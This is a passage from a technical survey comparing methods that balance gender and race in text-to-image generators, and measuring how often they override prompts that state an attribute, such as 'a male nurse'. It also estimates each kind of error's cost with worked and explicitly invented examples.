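Two broader benchmarks measure "overkill fairness", meaning diversity at the expense of historical accuracy. *MMDT* (2025) prompts image generators for the faces of historical groups and classifies the generated faces with FairFace, much as DoFaiR does. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure overkill fairness in seven video generators on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Six scored between 0.28 and 0.32, and Amazon's Nova Reel scored 0.45.

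Potter and colleagues suggest a trade-off, because video generators showed more of the ordinary skew than image generators but less overkill. Nova Reel fits this pattern for gender, with the worst overkill score and the most even split between men and women on prompts about stereotypes. However, the overkill score can't establish that diversity interventions caused the errors, although the name implies it. VideoCrafter2, an openly available model, scored 0.31 with no indication that its developers added such an intervention, so much of its score may come from ordinary mistakes about history.

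### Newer systems that search or check

More recent work on retrieval mostly aims at factual accuracy in general. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) checks the picture after it is generated. A language model lists facts that the prompt implies, and a vision model lists what is visible in a reference photograph. Another step combines the two lists and removes anything unsupported or merely conventional. The system turns the remaining facts into yes-or-no questions about the generated picture, then keeps, edits or regenerates the picture. For "the Statue of Liberty in 1890", it should detect a green statue and correct it to copper-brown, because the metal hadn't yet changed colour.

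On 99 history prompts, FAGER scored a real picture at least as high as a flawed DALL-E 3 image in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the better of two earlier methods. Counting ties as successes makes the task somewhat easier.

FAGER's distinction between facts and conventions is close to what a demographic gate needs. Lim and colleagues don't accept "oxygen atoms are red" as a fact about water molecules, even though diagrams often show them that way. By the same reasoning, a gate should treat "popes are men" as a fact but "technicians are men" as a convention. However, their categories of fact, such as colour, shape and number, don't include gender or ethnicity, and a reference photograph could introduce a new bias. If the photograph for "a nurse" shows a woman, the system has to treat her gender as incidental, or it will wrongly change every male nurse to match.

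Other systems search the web before generating an image. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) trains a language model to search in several steps, using what it finds in one source to decide what to look for next. That could help with the railway labourer, since a page about the railway may lead to another about its workforce. However, the paper's examples are landmarks, public figures and new products, where the search mainly has to find what something looks like rather than who was there.

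*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this kind search for every prompt, even when the generator already has the knowledge it needs. It trains the decision to search together with the image model and adjusts that decision each time the image model improves. A generator could use a similar decision to look up the workforce of the Central Pacific Railroad but not the gender balance of nurses. The training would need a different goal, because the paper's method rewards searching when the generator lacks knowledge. A generator can have learned that most nurses are women even when the prompt leaves the nurse's gender open.

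## Training a model to leave specified prompts unchanged

A developer can also do without a separate gate. The alternative is to change the image model's weights so that open prompts give balanced pictures and prompts that state or imply an attribute work as before. In general form, such training minimizes two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{balance}}(\text{open prompts}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\text{specified prompts})$$

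One loss term is low when the prompt "a doctor" produces images of men and women equally often. A second term is low when "a male doctor" produces the same images as it did before training. Fair Mapping's consistency loss, which covers both gendered and neutral prompts, is one version of the second term. Most published methods concentrate on the first term, and some omit the second.

### Balancing the finished faces

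The best-known method of this kind comes from Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. It judges the model by its finished pictures. For each training prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person", one round works as follows:

1. The model generates a batch of images, 24 in the gender experiment.
2. A classifier estimates the gender of the largest face in each image.
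3. A program draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution, such as half "male" and half "female". It then matches labels to images so that the faces have to change as little as possible overall.
4. The program averages this matching over all possible draws. Each image's target is the label it gets most often, and the confidence is how often it gets that label.
5. The loss penalizes images whose faces differ from their targets, but only where the confidence reaches a threshold.

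Shen and colleagues call this the distributional alignment loss:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i \ge C} \mathrm{CE}(h_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, $h_i$ is the classifier's estimate for image $i$, $y_i$ is the target, $c_i$ is the confidence, and $C$ is the threshold (0.8 for gender). The sum covers only images with $c_i \ge C$. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the estimate moves away from the target.

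Suppose the classifier gives the four CEOs in a small batch probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70 of being male. The matching assigns "female" to the 0.70 image first, because that face needs the least change. Four random labels include at least one "female" 15 times out of 16, so the target for that image is "female" with a confidence of 0.94. The target for the 0.99 image is "male" with the same confidence. The other two targets have a confidence of only 0.69, so the loss excludes those images. In a batch of 24, the loss pushes ten images towards "female" and ten towards "male", and excludes the other four.

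A second loss compares each image with the one that a frozen copy of the original model draws from the same noise. In the gender experiment, this loss has a weight of 8 if the original face already matches the target, which discourages any change. If the face has to change, the weight drops to 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on it. This makes the training selective among images for one open prompt, but it doesn't distinguish "a doctor" from "a male doctor". A third loss keeps the faces realistic by comparing them with real photographs.

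### The adjusted gradient

To reduce these losses, the training program has to calculate how each weight affects the finished picture. That is difficult because the network runs about 20 times per picture, and each step starts from the result of the one before. The exact effect of the weights $\theta$ on the finished (compressed) picture $z_0$ has the form

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_t A_t B_t \frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

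where $\epsilon^{(t)}$ is the noise estimate at step $t$, $A_t$ is a fixed weight for that step, and $B_t$ multiplies together the effects of all the steps that follow. If each later step enlarged a change by half, a change at the first of 20 steps would be more than 2,000 times larger by the end. The earliest steps then swamp the rest, and their contribution varies wildly from one image to another. In a test with this exact gradient, the loss hadn't fallen after 1,000 rounds.

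Shen and colleagues replace $B_t$ with the identity matrix and $A_t$ with 1. The adjusted gradient weights each step's direct contribution equally and ignores its effects through later steps. It is no longer the true gradient, but training with it reduces the loss.

Shen and colleagues mostly trained the text encoder through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the original ones. Training the text encoder alone lowered gender bias from 0.67 to 0.23. Training only the denoising network lowered it to 0.22, and training only five artificial tokens placed before the prompt lowered it to 0.24. But changing the denoising network sometimes spoiled the skin texture, and it produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. The researchers therefore recommend changing the parts that process language.

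### Balancing gender and race together

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. Race had four groups: Asian, Black, Indian, and a merged group of white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, whom the classifier couldn't reliably tell apart. The bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. For two genders, it equals twice the parity gap. The last column treats each combination of gender and race as a separate group, giving eight groups.

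| Model | Gender | Race | Gender by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Trained on gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Trained on race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained on both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Every picture from one group | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The original model scored 0.21, close to the worst possible score of 0.25. After joint training, the score fell to 0.06. With the 160 images per occupation used in the test, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.03 by chance. Training on race alone made the gender skew slightly worse, so a developer who wants both balanced should train on both.

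The target shares can also be unequal. In another run, Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% older people while balancing gender and race, and got 24.8% on average.

The effect was weaker on 40 occupational captions from the web, where gender bias fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and race bias only from 0.39 to 0.30. For one of these captions, "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", training lowered the gender score from 0.84 to 0.03 and the race score from 0.45 to 0.32. A word list might have blocked the race intervention because the caption contains "white", but the trained model doesn't use a word list.

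### What happens to prompts that state an attribute

Nothing in the training keeps the model's output for "a male doctor" unchanged. The paper's evidence on specified prompts is a set of example pictures for 19 prompts that real users wrote. When asked for a beautiful painting of a woman, the trained model still painted women. More of them were Asian than before, but Black and Indian women didn't become more common. The prompt stated gender and left ethnicity open, so the model handled gender correctly but didn't diversify ethnicity enough. It also drew a less recognizable Snoop Dogg, which might be mild over-diversification, since naming a person specifies their appearance.

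Prompts that use "woman" without an occupation are easier than "a male nurse", because the training had changed how the model responds to occupations. The paper doesn't report how often such prompts produce the correct gender, so rates have to come from later tests by other researchers.

The loss balances every training prompt, so the choice of prompts partly determines what gets debiased. Shen and colleagues also trained a version on occupations, sports, personal descriptions and more detailed captions. The captions include a bearded writer ("he is smoking a cigarette"), Salvador Dalí and Lady Gaga. For each of these, the alignment loss pushes about half the pictures towards the wrong gender. One test caption describes an old barbarian warrior with a moustache, and the bias score improves if some of the warriors are women. Anyone using this method should first remove such prompts, which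 means deciding once for each training prompt, as a gate would, whether it leaves gender or ethnicity open.

### A list of concepts to preserve

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give the second term of the general formula an explicit form. Their method changes only the matrices that turn the text embedding into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. A developer supplies a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, and the method finds the matrix $W$ that minimizes

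$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

Here $c$ is a concept's embedding and $v_i^*$ is the new output wanted for an edited concept. To balance "doctor", the target is the old output plus adjustable amounts of "male" and "female". The second sum penalizes any change to the preserved concepts. Because every term is a squared distance, a single formula gives the best $W$, with no gradual training:

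$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

To see what the preserve list does, suppose the layer takes two-number embeddings and outputs a single number, positive for male and zero for balanced. The old weights are (1, 2), and the developer wants "a doctor" to give zero.

| Prompt | Embedding | Old weights (1, 2) | "Doctor" edited, nothing preserved (0, 2) | "Male doctor" also preserved (0, 3) |
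|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "a male doctor" | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "a gentleman doctor" | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Without a preserve list, the smallest weight change that debiases "a doctor" also weakens the specified gender in "a male doctor". Adding "a male doctor" to the preserve list restores its original behavior exactly. "A gentleman doctor" is on neither the edit list nor the preserve list, so its output under the new weights is unconstrained.

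A developer can read the preserve list to see which concepts debiasing should leave unchanged. A developer who wants popes to stay male can add "pope" to it. But the list protects only what its entries cover. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that, in concept removal, paraphrases consistently get around closed-form edits based on a few short prompts. A preserve list that contains "male doctor" may likewise fail to protect paraphrases of it.

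Gandikota and colleagues used the preserve list mainly to keep professions they had already balanced from shifting when they edited others. Making doctors female, for example, might also make teachers female. Their program generates test images after each edit, adjusts the amounts of "male" and "female", and moves a profession to the preserve list once its shares of men and women are within five percentage points of the target. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.22. An earlier closed-form method, TIME, reached 0.44, and adding the preserve list lowered that to 0.31. Gandikota and colleagues don't report how often "a male doctor" still produces a man.

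### LightFair's three losses

*LightFair* also trains the text encoder through a low-rank adapter, but it compares embeddings, which avoids sending gradients through the whole generation process. Its first loss makes the embedding of "a doctor" equally distant from the average embeddings of pictures of male and female doctors. The third keeps it near the centre of all those pictures. Only the second involves prompts that state an attribute:

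$$\ell_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $A$ is the set of attribute values, $s_i$ is the distance between a prompt such as "a male doctor" and the average picture of a male doctor, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of these distances. The term is satisfied when "male doctor" and "female doctor" match their pictures equally well, even if both match poorly, so it isn't a selectivity term. No term compares either prompt with its old embedding.

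LightFair's two-stage sampling doesn't make the debiasing selective either. It switches from the original encoder to the debiased one at the same point for every prompt, so "a male doctor" passes through the debiased encoder too.

### What a developer gains and gives up

If the model's own weights determine which prompts are debiased, it needs no second model or detection threshold and can generate images as fast as before. Speed matters in practice, and OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 without a second rewrite to avoid the delay. Gandikota and colleagues' edit to the weights takes less than a minute to compute and adds nothing to generation time. A change to the weights is also harder to remove from an openly distributed model than a separate filter. Gandikota and colleagues point out, in discussing offensive content, that anyone who has the files can delete such a filter.

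A retrained model doesn't record whether it treated a prompt as open, which makes its mistakes harder to correct. If a word list or a language model wrongly classifies "a pope" as open, a developer can find and change that classification. But when a retrained model draws a female pope, the error is spread over many weights, and the developer can only generate more pictures to see how far it extends. Correcting it means changing the training prompts and retraining, and each of Shen and colleagues' main runs took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors. With EquiSteer, a developer can multiply a threshold by 1.5 and test the result the same day.

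A developer can easily switch the intervention off for the whole model by unloading the adapter or restoring the old matrices. To switch it off only for prompts about popes, the developer would again need a gate that recognizes those prompts.

### Prompts that bring the skew back

Three papers measured these methods on Stable Diffusion. For gender, their scores are the same quantity, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when every picture shows one gender. The third paper, *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is by a different team from the one behind FairPro.

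| Test prompts | Original | Unified Concept Editing | Shen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues: 35 professions | 0.67 | 0.22 | Not tested |
| Park and colleagues: 36 occupations, short prompts | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Park and colleagues: the same, with a background | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Shen and colleagues: 50 other occupations | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Each method did best in its own developers' test, and their ranking reversed between the second row and the last. Differences between the classifiers explain some of this. But adding a background to the prompt made both methods less effective even with the same classifier and occupations, so the balance they learned depends partly on how the user words the prompt.

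*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* looks for such wordings deliberately. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the program scores the candidates by

$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(A = a \mid \text{image } i,\, s)\Big)$$

The first part is high when the prompt $s$ reads naturally. The second is high when a classifier, reading the image model's activations over $K$ generations, predicts the chosen attribute value $a$, such as "male". The resulting prompts are readable but produce skewed images. One such prompt describes a bespectacled scientist in a modern laboratory full of beakers and complex equipment.

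The researchers applied this to the model that Shen and colleagues had debiased, using about 100 prompts per method and 10 images per prompt:

| Source of the prompts | Men, original model | Men, debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' test prompts | 53% | 49% |
| Language model, no search | 69% | 59% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% |
| Search for male-skewed prompts | 91% | 76% |

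The first row's overall figure is 53% despite a strong skew within occupations, because male-dominated and female-dominated occupations cancel out. The 49% reflects real balance within occupations. The search then raised the share of men to 76%. Telling a language model to write stereotyped prompts gave 73%, a difference within the margin of error, so finding the weakness doesn't take a sophisticated attack.

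In the other direction, the search never produced a majority of women on this model. Its prompts gave 42% women, compared with 36% for prompts from the language model alone. For race, ordinary prompts from the language model raised the share of white people from 28% to 48%, while the search for white-skewed prompts reached only about 40%. Unoptimized prompts were therefore enough to undo much of the racial balance.

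The researchers removed prompts that revealed the attribute, which made up 22% of those from the strongest search for men on the debiased model. But one of the found prompts shown in the paper describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being", which states the gender, and another puts an engineer in a red dress, which many people would say implies it. If a few such prompts survived the filter, part of the measured skew comes from the model correctly following the text.

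### Changed houses and a way to preserve them

Training can also change parts of the image other than the person. Park and colleagues show this with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Unified Concept Editing made the men more racially diverse, but it also changed the style and materials of the houses and gave some men from under-represented groups poorer houses, replacing one stereotype with another. A score based only on the faces would still improve.

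Their remedy, Entanglement-Free Attention, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small network to some of the cross-attention layers. The new network adds the tokens of an attribute, such as "female", to those of the user's prompt and predicts how much attention each region of the picture should give them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\big[QK^T/\sqrt{d},\; AP_a(z_t)\big]\big)\,[V, V_a]$$

Here $AP_a(z_t)$ is the network's prediction from the half-finished picture $z_t$, $V_a$ holds the values of the attribute's tokens, and the square brackets join the two sets. The training pictures show women, and a mask marks where the person is. When the prompt also says "female", the loss penalizes any attention to the added tokens. When the prompt says "male", the network has to restore the woman inside the mask, and the loss penalizes attention to the added tokens only outside it. The masks are needed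 only during training.

On short occupation prompts, Entanglement-Free Attention lowered the gender score from 0.71 to 0.06 and preserved backgrounds far better than the other methods. Park and colleagues also tested 14,926 captions of scenes without people, where a selective method should change nothing. They measured the difference from the original model's pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is 0 for identical sets. For the versions that balance gender, the distance was 0.23 for Entanglement-Free Attention, 1.92 for Shen and colleagues' method and 11.65 for Unified Concept Editing.

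This selectivity applies to places in the picture, not to the prompt's description of the person. The program picks "male" or "female" at random for every image without checking the prompt. If it picks "female" for "a male doctor", the network will probably override the user's word, because it was trained on cases where the prompt contains "male" and the picture should show a woman. The method therefore needs a prior check that keeps it from running on any prompt that specifies who should appear.

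## How often the decision is wrong, and what each error costs

Most of these methods have published results for open prompts but few or none for prompts like "a male nurse". In the EquiSteer paper, Gaintseva and colleagues partly fill that gap by comparing seven systems on both kinds of prompt.

### Seven systems on the same prompts

The comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the eight professions from EquiSteer's other tests. For prompts that state a gender, such as "A photo of a female pilot", each figure is an average over three runs of 100 images per profession. CLIP labels the person in each of these images as a man or a woman. SelfDisc, also in the comparison, learns a direction for each gender inside the denoising network.

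| System | Parity gap on open prompts | "Female" prompts that gave a woman | "Male" prompts that gave a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.403 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.167 | 90.9% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.264 | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| SelfDisc | 0.244 | 99.8% | 64.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.400 | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Weak push on the embedding (Kim and colleagues) | 0.167 | 99.1% | 96.5% |
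| EquiSteer | 0.051 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

All five of EquiSteer's competitors preserve "female" better than "male". Stereotypes about the professions don't explain this in general, since four of the eight professions default to men. Fair Diffusion generated a man for only 29% of the "male pilot" prompts, compared with 40% for "male nurse".

More likely, the push towards "female" is stronger than the push towards "male". If all of Fair Diffusion's random pushes worked, both columns would show about 50%. The actual figures suggest that nearly every push towards "female" overrode the word "male", while fewer than one in five pushes towards "male" overrode the word "female". On Stable Diffusion 2 the difference almost disappears, with averages of 73% for "female" prompts and 76.5% for "male" ones. A developer therefore can't assume that the asymmetry will carry over to other methods or models.

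Unified Concept Editing fails in a different pattern. It kept male doctors and technicians male 99% of the time, but male fashion designers only 74% of the time and male nurses 54%. The stereotype does seem to matter here, which the 87.3% average obscures. The method also barely reduced the skew on open prompts, so in this test it overrode requests with almost no benefit.

Fair Diffusion's design may explain its low score. Friedrich and colleagues describe a lookup table of biased concepts, such as "firefighter", with instructions for steering the image when the system recognizes one in a prompt. A table of this kind would presumably trigger on "a male nurse" as well as "a nurse", since both contain the word "nurse". It might not trigger on "a pope", but only because nobody had added popes to the table.

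All these numbers come from the EquiSteer paper, which is a reason for caution because it proposes one of the methods being compared. A rival method can do badly because of its settings, and developers of a new method have little incentive to tune the old ones. The choice of model is at least fair to the older methods, since Kim and colleagues, whose test protocol EquiSteer follows, note that the developers of those methods had used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. But EquiSteer does less well on another team's prompts. With the wording and professions from FairImagen's tests, its average gap on SDXL was 0.173 to 0.180, more than twice the 0.075 from its own test. That was still less than half of FairImagen's gap of 0.372 to 0.382.

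*LightFair* isn't in the table, but it reports no overrides in its own small test, which used several prompts that state a gender and generated 20 images for each. That rules out an override rate as high as Fair Diffusion's. It doesn't show that the rate is near zero, because a method that overrode 10% of requests would still produce 20 correct images in a row about 12% of the time.

### High preservation from doing very little

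A second comparison shows that the preservation rate can mislead on its own. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 83 professions with prompts like "a photo of a woman who works as a plumber" and used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to label the gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) measures the same two failures: the wrong gender when the prompt states one, and a gender skew when it doesn't.

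Wu and colleagues' own method, SAE Debias, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the text encoder's output as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They ran 257,478 short biographies through it and averaged the features of the men and of the women in each of 28 professions. For a new prompt, the program shifts the vector for the job word slightly along the difference between the two averages:

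$$z' = z + W_{\text{dec}}\,\gamma\,(\mu_{\text{male}} - \mu_{\text{female}})$$

Here $z$ is the original vector, $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns features back into a vector, and $\gamma$ is a small negative number. The method does not check whether the prompt states a gender.

These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column is the share of the more common gender, averaged over the professions.

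| Method | "Man" prompts that gave a woman | "Woman" prompts that gave a man | Majority share on open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFID | 1.41% | 0.00% | 83.7% |
| CLIP-clip | 1.08% | 0.12% | 83.4% |
| Prompt Debias | 0.52% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| SAE Debias | 0.60% | 0.12% | 81.9% |

Three of the four methods almost never override a stated gender, but they also leave the open prompts heavily skewed. With ten images per profession, a balanced generator would score about 62% in the last column, because small samples are rarely split evenly. SAE Debias scores 20 points above that. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the majority share from 85.2% to 83.5%. One reason may be that the formula, as printed, moves every profession towards the female average, including nursing.

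Prompt Debias, an earlier method that edits the text embedding, turned nearly everyone into a man, whatever the prompt said. This is the reverse of the asymmetry in EquiSteer's comparison. But on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Prompt Debias overrode 9% of "man" prompts and 15% of "woman" prompts. Its majority share on that model was 76.6%, the lowest of the four, although the paper claims that SAE Debias had the lowest share on every model.

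Wu and colleagues also combine the two override rates into a single score, following earlier work:

$$MR_C = \sqrt{MR_O^2 + (MR_F - MR_M)^2}$$

$MR_O$ is the overall share of wrong genders, and $MR_F$ and $MR_M$ are the shares for female and male prompts. The second term penalizes a method that gets one gender wrong more often than the other. Applied to the first table, the formula gives Fair Diffusion 0.54. A generator that ignored the stated gender and drew men and women equally often would get a better score, 0.50, even though half its pictures would be wrong, compared with 31% for Fair Diffusion. Reporting $MR_F$ and $MR_M$ side by side is therefore more useful than the combined score.

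### Separating the gate from everything after it

All of these rates are end-to-end, so they combine errors that need different fixes. When "a male nurse" produces a woman, the gate may have failed to detect the word "male", the image model may have failed to follow it even though no debiasing was applied, or the classifier may have mislabelled a man as a woman.

The most direct approach is to record the gate's decision for every image and compare it with a human's reading of the prompt. EquiSteer computes the decision once per image, so recording it costs almost nothing. If only the finished pictures are available, two extra runs allow an estimate. In the first, the developer switches the intervention off, and a share $g$ of the images shows the stated attribute. In the second, the developer removes the gate so that the intervention runs on every prompt, and the share is $h$. If the gate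 wrongly lets through a share $m$ of the prompts, the normal run should show the attribute in a share

$$R = (1-m)\,g + m\,h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{g-R}{g-h}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $g$ is 98%, $h$ is 50% and $R$ is 95%. Five in 100 pictures look wrong, but two of those would be wrong without any intervention. The gate's mistakes cause the other three. Since half of its mistakes still give the right gender by chance, the gate must have been wrong on about six prompts in 100.

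In EquiSteer's race experiment on SDXL, 89.0% of images showed the stated race with the intervention off, and 85.7% did with it on at the default threshold. Most of the misses at that threshold are therefore not due to the gate. If wrongly steered images show the stated race one time in five, the gate misjudged about 5% of the prompts at the default threshold and about 40% at double the threshold. This estimate is rough, because the prompts the gate misjudges may also be easier to steer.

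Estimating how many of the errors come from the classifier requires human labels. The problem is small for gender, where CLIP agreed with GPT-4o on 98.4% of SDXL images and 99.7% of SANA images. For race, they agreed on 59.5% and 45.7%. CLIP recognized as white only 5% of the people in SANA images whom GPT-4o had labelled white. If that held for prompts that state a race, a generator that drew a white person for every "white doctor" prompt would appear to fail 95% of the time. Human labels have limits too, since EquiSteer's two annotators agreed on race for only about four images in five.

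### Counting the mistakes in 10,000 prompts

The number of mistakes depends on both the error rates and what people ask for. All the rates and prompt mixes in the next two tables are invented.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, each for a picture of one person. It wrongly withholds debiasing from 20% of the prompts that leave gender open and wrongly applies it to 2% of the prompts that state or imply a gender. Debiasing picks a man or a woman with equal odds, so half of the pictures debiased by mistake still show the gender the prompt called for.

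| Type of service | Open prompts | Stated or implied | Skewed default left in place | Wrongly varied | Visibly wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 60 | 30 |
| Stock photographs | 9,500 | 500 | 1,900 | 10 | 5 |
| History lessons | 1,000 | 9,000 | 200 | 180 | 90 |

The same gate produces 18 times as many visibly wrong pictures for the history teacher as for the stock photographer, so a company that tested it mainly on stock photographs could reasonably conclude that it almost never fails.

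The 1,400 errors in the first row are much harder to see because no single picture is wrong on its own. If the model's default is 90% one gender, those pictures include about 140 people of the other gender, 560 fewer than the 700 an even split would give.

Moving the gate's threshold trades one error for the other. With the general mix, three settings might look like this:

| Setting | Open prompts blocked | Other prompts allowed through | Default left in place | Wrongly varied | Total gate errors |
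|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 0.5% | 2,800 | 15 | 2,815 |
| Middle | 20% | 2% | 1,400 | 60 | 1,460 |
| Eager | 5% | 15% | 350 | 450 | 800 |

The eager setting makes the fewest errors in total, but 30 times as many over-diversification errors as the cautious one. The best setting depends on how bad an over-diversification error is compared with the other kind. Moving from cautious to middle adds 45 over-diversification errors and removes 1,400 of the other kind, which is worthwhile unless over-diversification is more than 31 times as bad. Moving from middle to eager adds 390 and removes 1,050, which is worthwhile only if over-diversification is less than 2.7 times as bad.

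The same calculation can be done with EquiSteer's measured rates for three models, taken from the threshold experiment. The prompt mix is still invented: 7,000 open prompts and 3,000 that state a gender, split evenly between the two genders. The "gain" is the number of additional pictures showing the rarer gender on open prompts.

| Change in threshold multiplier | Gain | Additional requests overridden | Gain per overridden request |
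|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, from 1 to 2 | 420 | 14 | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1 to 1.5 | 875 | 84 | 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.5 to 2 | 105 | 123 | 0.9 |
| SANA, from 1 to 1.5 | 581 | 158 | 3.7 |
| SANA, from 1.5 to 2 | 35 | 1,125 | 0.03 |

Gaintseva and colleagues call 1.5 the safe setting for long prompts on SANA. On short prompts, with this mix, moving from the default to 1.5 overrides one request for every four or so pictures gained. The default is better for someone who thinks an override is ten times as bad as a missing woman or man. The smaller gains could be noise, but the last row has so many overrides for so little gain that no reasonable weighting would favour it.

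### Where the failures come from

An error rate from one template also depends on which difficulties the template leaves out. Five causes of failure are worth testing separately.

| Cause | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Implied attribute | "a medieval pope" | The gate finds no gender word and varies gender |
| Several people | "two nuns and their gardener" | The gate makes one decision for all three |
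| Ambiguous word | "an Asian fusion chef" | The gate takes the cuisine for the chef's ethnicity |
| Another language | "eine Ärztin" (German for a female doctor) | The gate misses the ending that marks a woman |
| Earlier turn in a conversation | "Now draw the nurse at work", after a message about the user's grandfather | The gate checks only the last message and varies gender |

Errors are best documented for implied attributes, such as the gender of a pope. In tests of 4o image generation, OpenAI found mismatches in 3% of images for prompts that settled the attribute. DivBench and DoFaiR both show that unconditional interventions do worse on such prompts. EquiSteer's comparison and Wu and colleagues' comparison both leave out prompts with implied attributes, so a score of 99% in either is not evidence of how well a method handles them.

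EquiSteer reduced the parity gap in scenes with two people, but much less on SANA than on SDXL. With the template "A {profession} talking to a {profession}, professional setting", the gap fell from 0.230 to 0.168 on SANA and from 0.238 to 0.025 on SDXL. Every prompt left both people's genders open, so the test doesn't cover the harder case in which only one is stated. *DebFilter* (2026), which adjusts the values in the cross-attention layers, claims control over individual objects in a picture. That could help the generator vary the gardener without changing the nuns, once a gate has identified whose gender the prompt leaves open.

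Even a gate that decided separately for each person would be more likely to make a mistake in a crowded scene. If it were wrong about each person 5% of the time, independently, it would make at least one mistake in 26% of pictures of six people.

Ambiguous words can cause either error. In "an Asian fusion chef", "Asian" describes the cuisine, but the gate treats it as the chef's ethnicity and skips debiasing. A gate trained to ignore "Asian" before the name of a cuisine might also ignore it in "an Asian pastry chef", where it probably does describe the person, and apply debiasing by mistake. Pairs of prompts like these would measure the problem better than a large set of ordinary prompts, because the wording is nearly the same but the correct decision differs.

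In other languages, designers must decide what counts as a stated gender as well as how to detect it. German "Ärztin" always means a female doctor, but "Arzt" can mean a male doctor or a doctor of any gender, so it isn't clear whether a prompt that uses it states a gender. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". If a program translates a Turkish prompt into English before the gate runs and renders that pronoun as "he", it adds a gender the user never stated. Gaintseva et al. and Wu et al. used English prompts, so their rates don't apply to other languages.

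They also tested single prompts, with no conversation before them. In a system like the one OpenAI built for DALL-E 3, a chatbot writes the final prompt and could carry the grandfather's gender forward by adding "male". A gate that reads only the final prompt depends on the chatbot to do this. A researcher could measure the effect by moving "male" from prompts like "a male nurse" into an earlier message and comparing the error rates.

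### Who pays for each error

Over-diversification most immediately affects the person who typed the prompt. Someone who asks for a male nurse and gets a woman has to try again, and may pay for each attempt. If the prompt was historical, the picture can also mislead people who never used the generator. A pupil who sees a picture of the US constitutional convention with Black delegates may think that Black Americans had a say in it, when in fact they were excluded.

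Under-diversification mostly harms people other than the user. A person who asks for "a doctor" and gets a man has a usable picture, but many such pictures together can change viewers' beliefs about who does which job, as the studies in Smith and colleagues' survey suggest. Under-diversification also burdens users in the missing group, who have to describe themselves in every prompt to get a picture that resembles them, while others get one by default.

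Following a stated attribute can serve inclusion as well as accuracy, because people often state an attribute when the default leaves them out. A system that overrides "a male nurse" or "a Black doctor" therefore fails some of the same people that diversity interventions are supposed to help. For example, Unified Concept Editing's 54% for male nurses is over-diversification by definition, but it reproduces the stereotype that nurses are women.

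### Whether the two errors deserve equal weight

DivBench's F1 score weights the two errors equally, but there is a good argument that over-diversification is worse. A user who wanted a female doctor and got a man can add "female" to the prompt, but that fix isn't available to a user whose prompt already included the word. Over-diversification can also lead a company to withdraw the feature for everyone, as Google did when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

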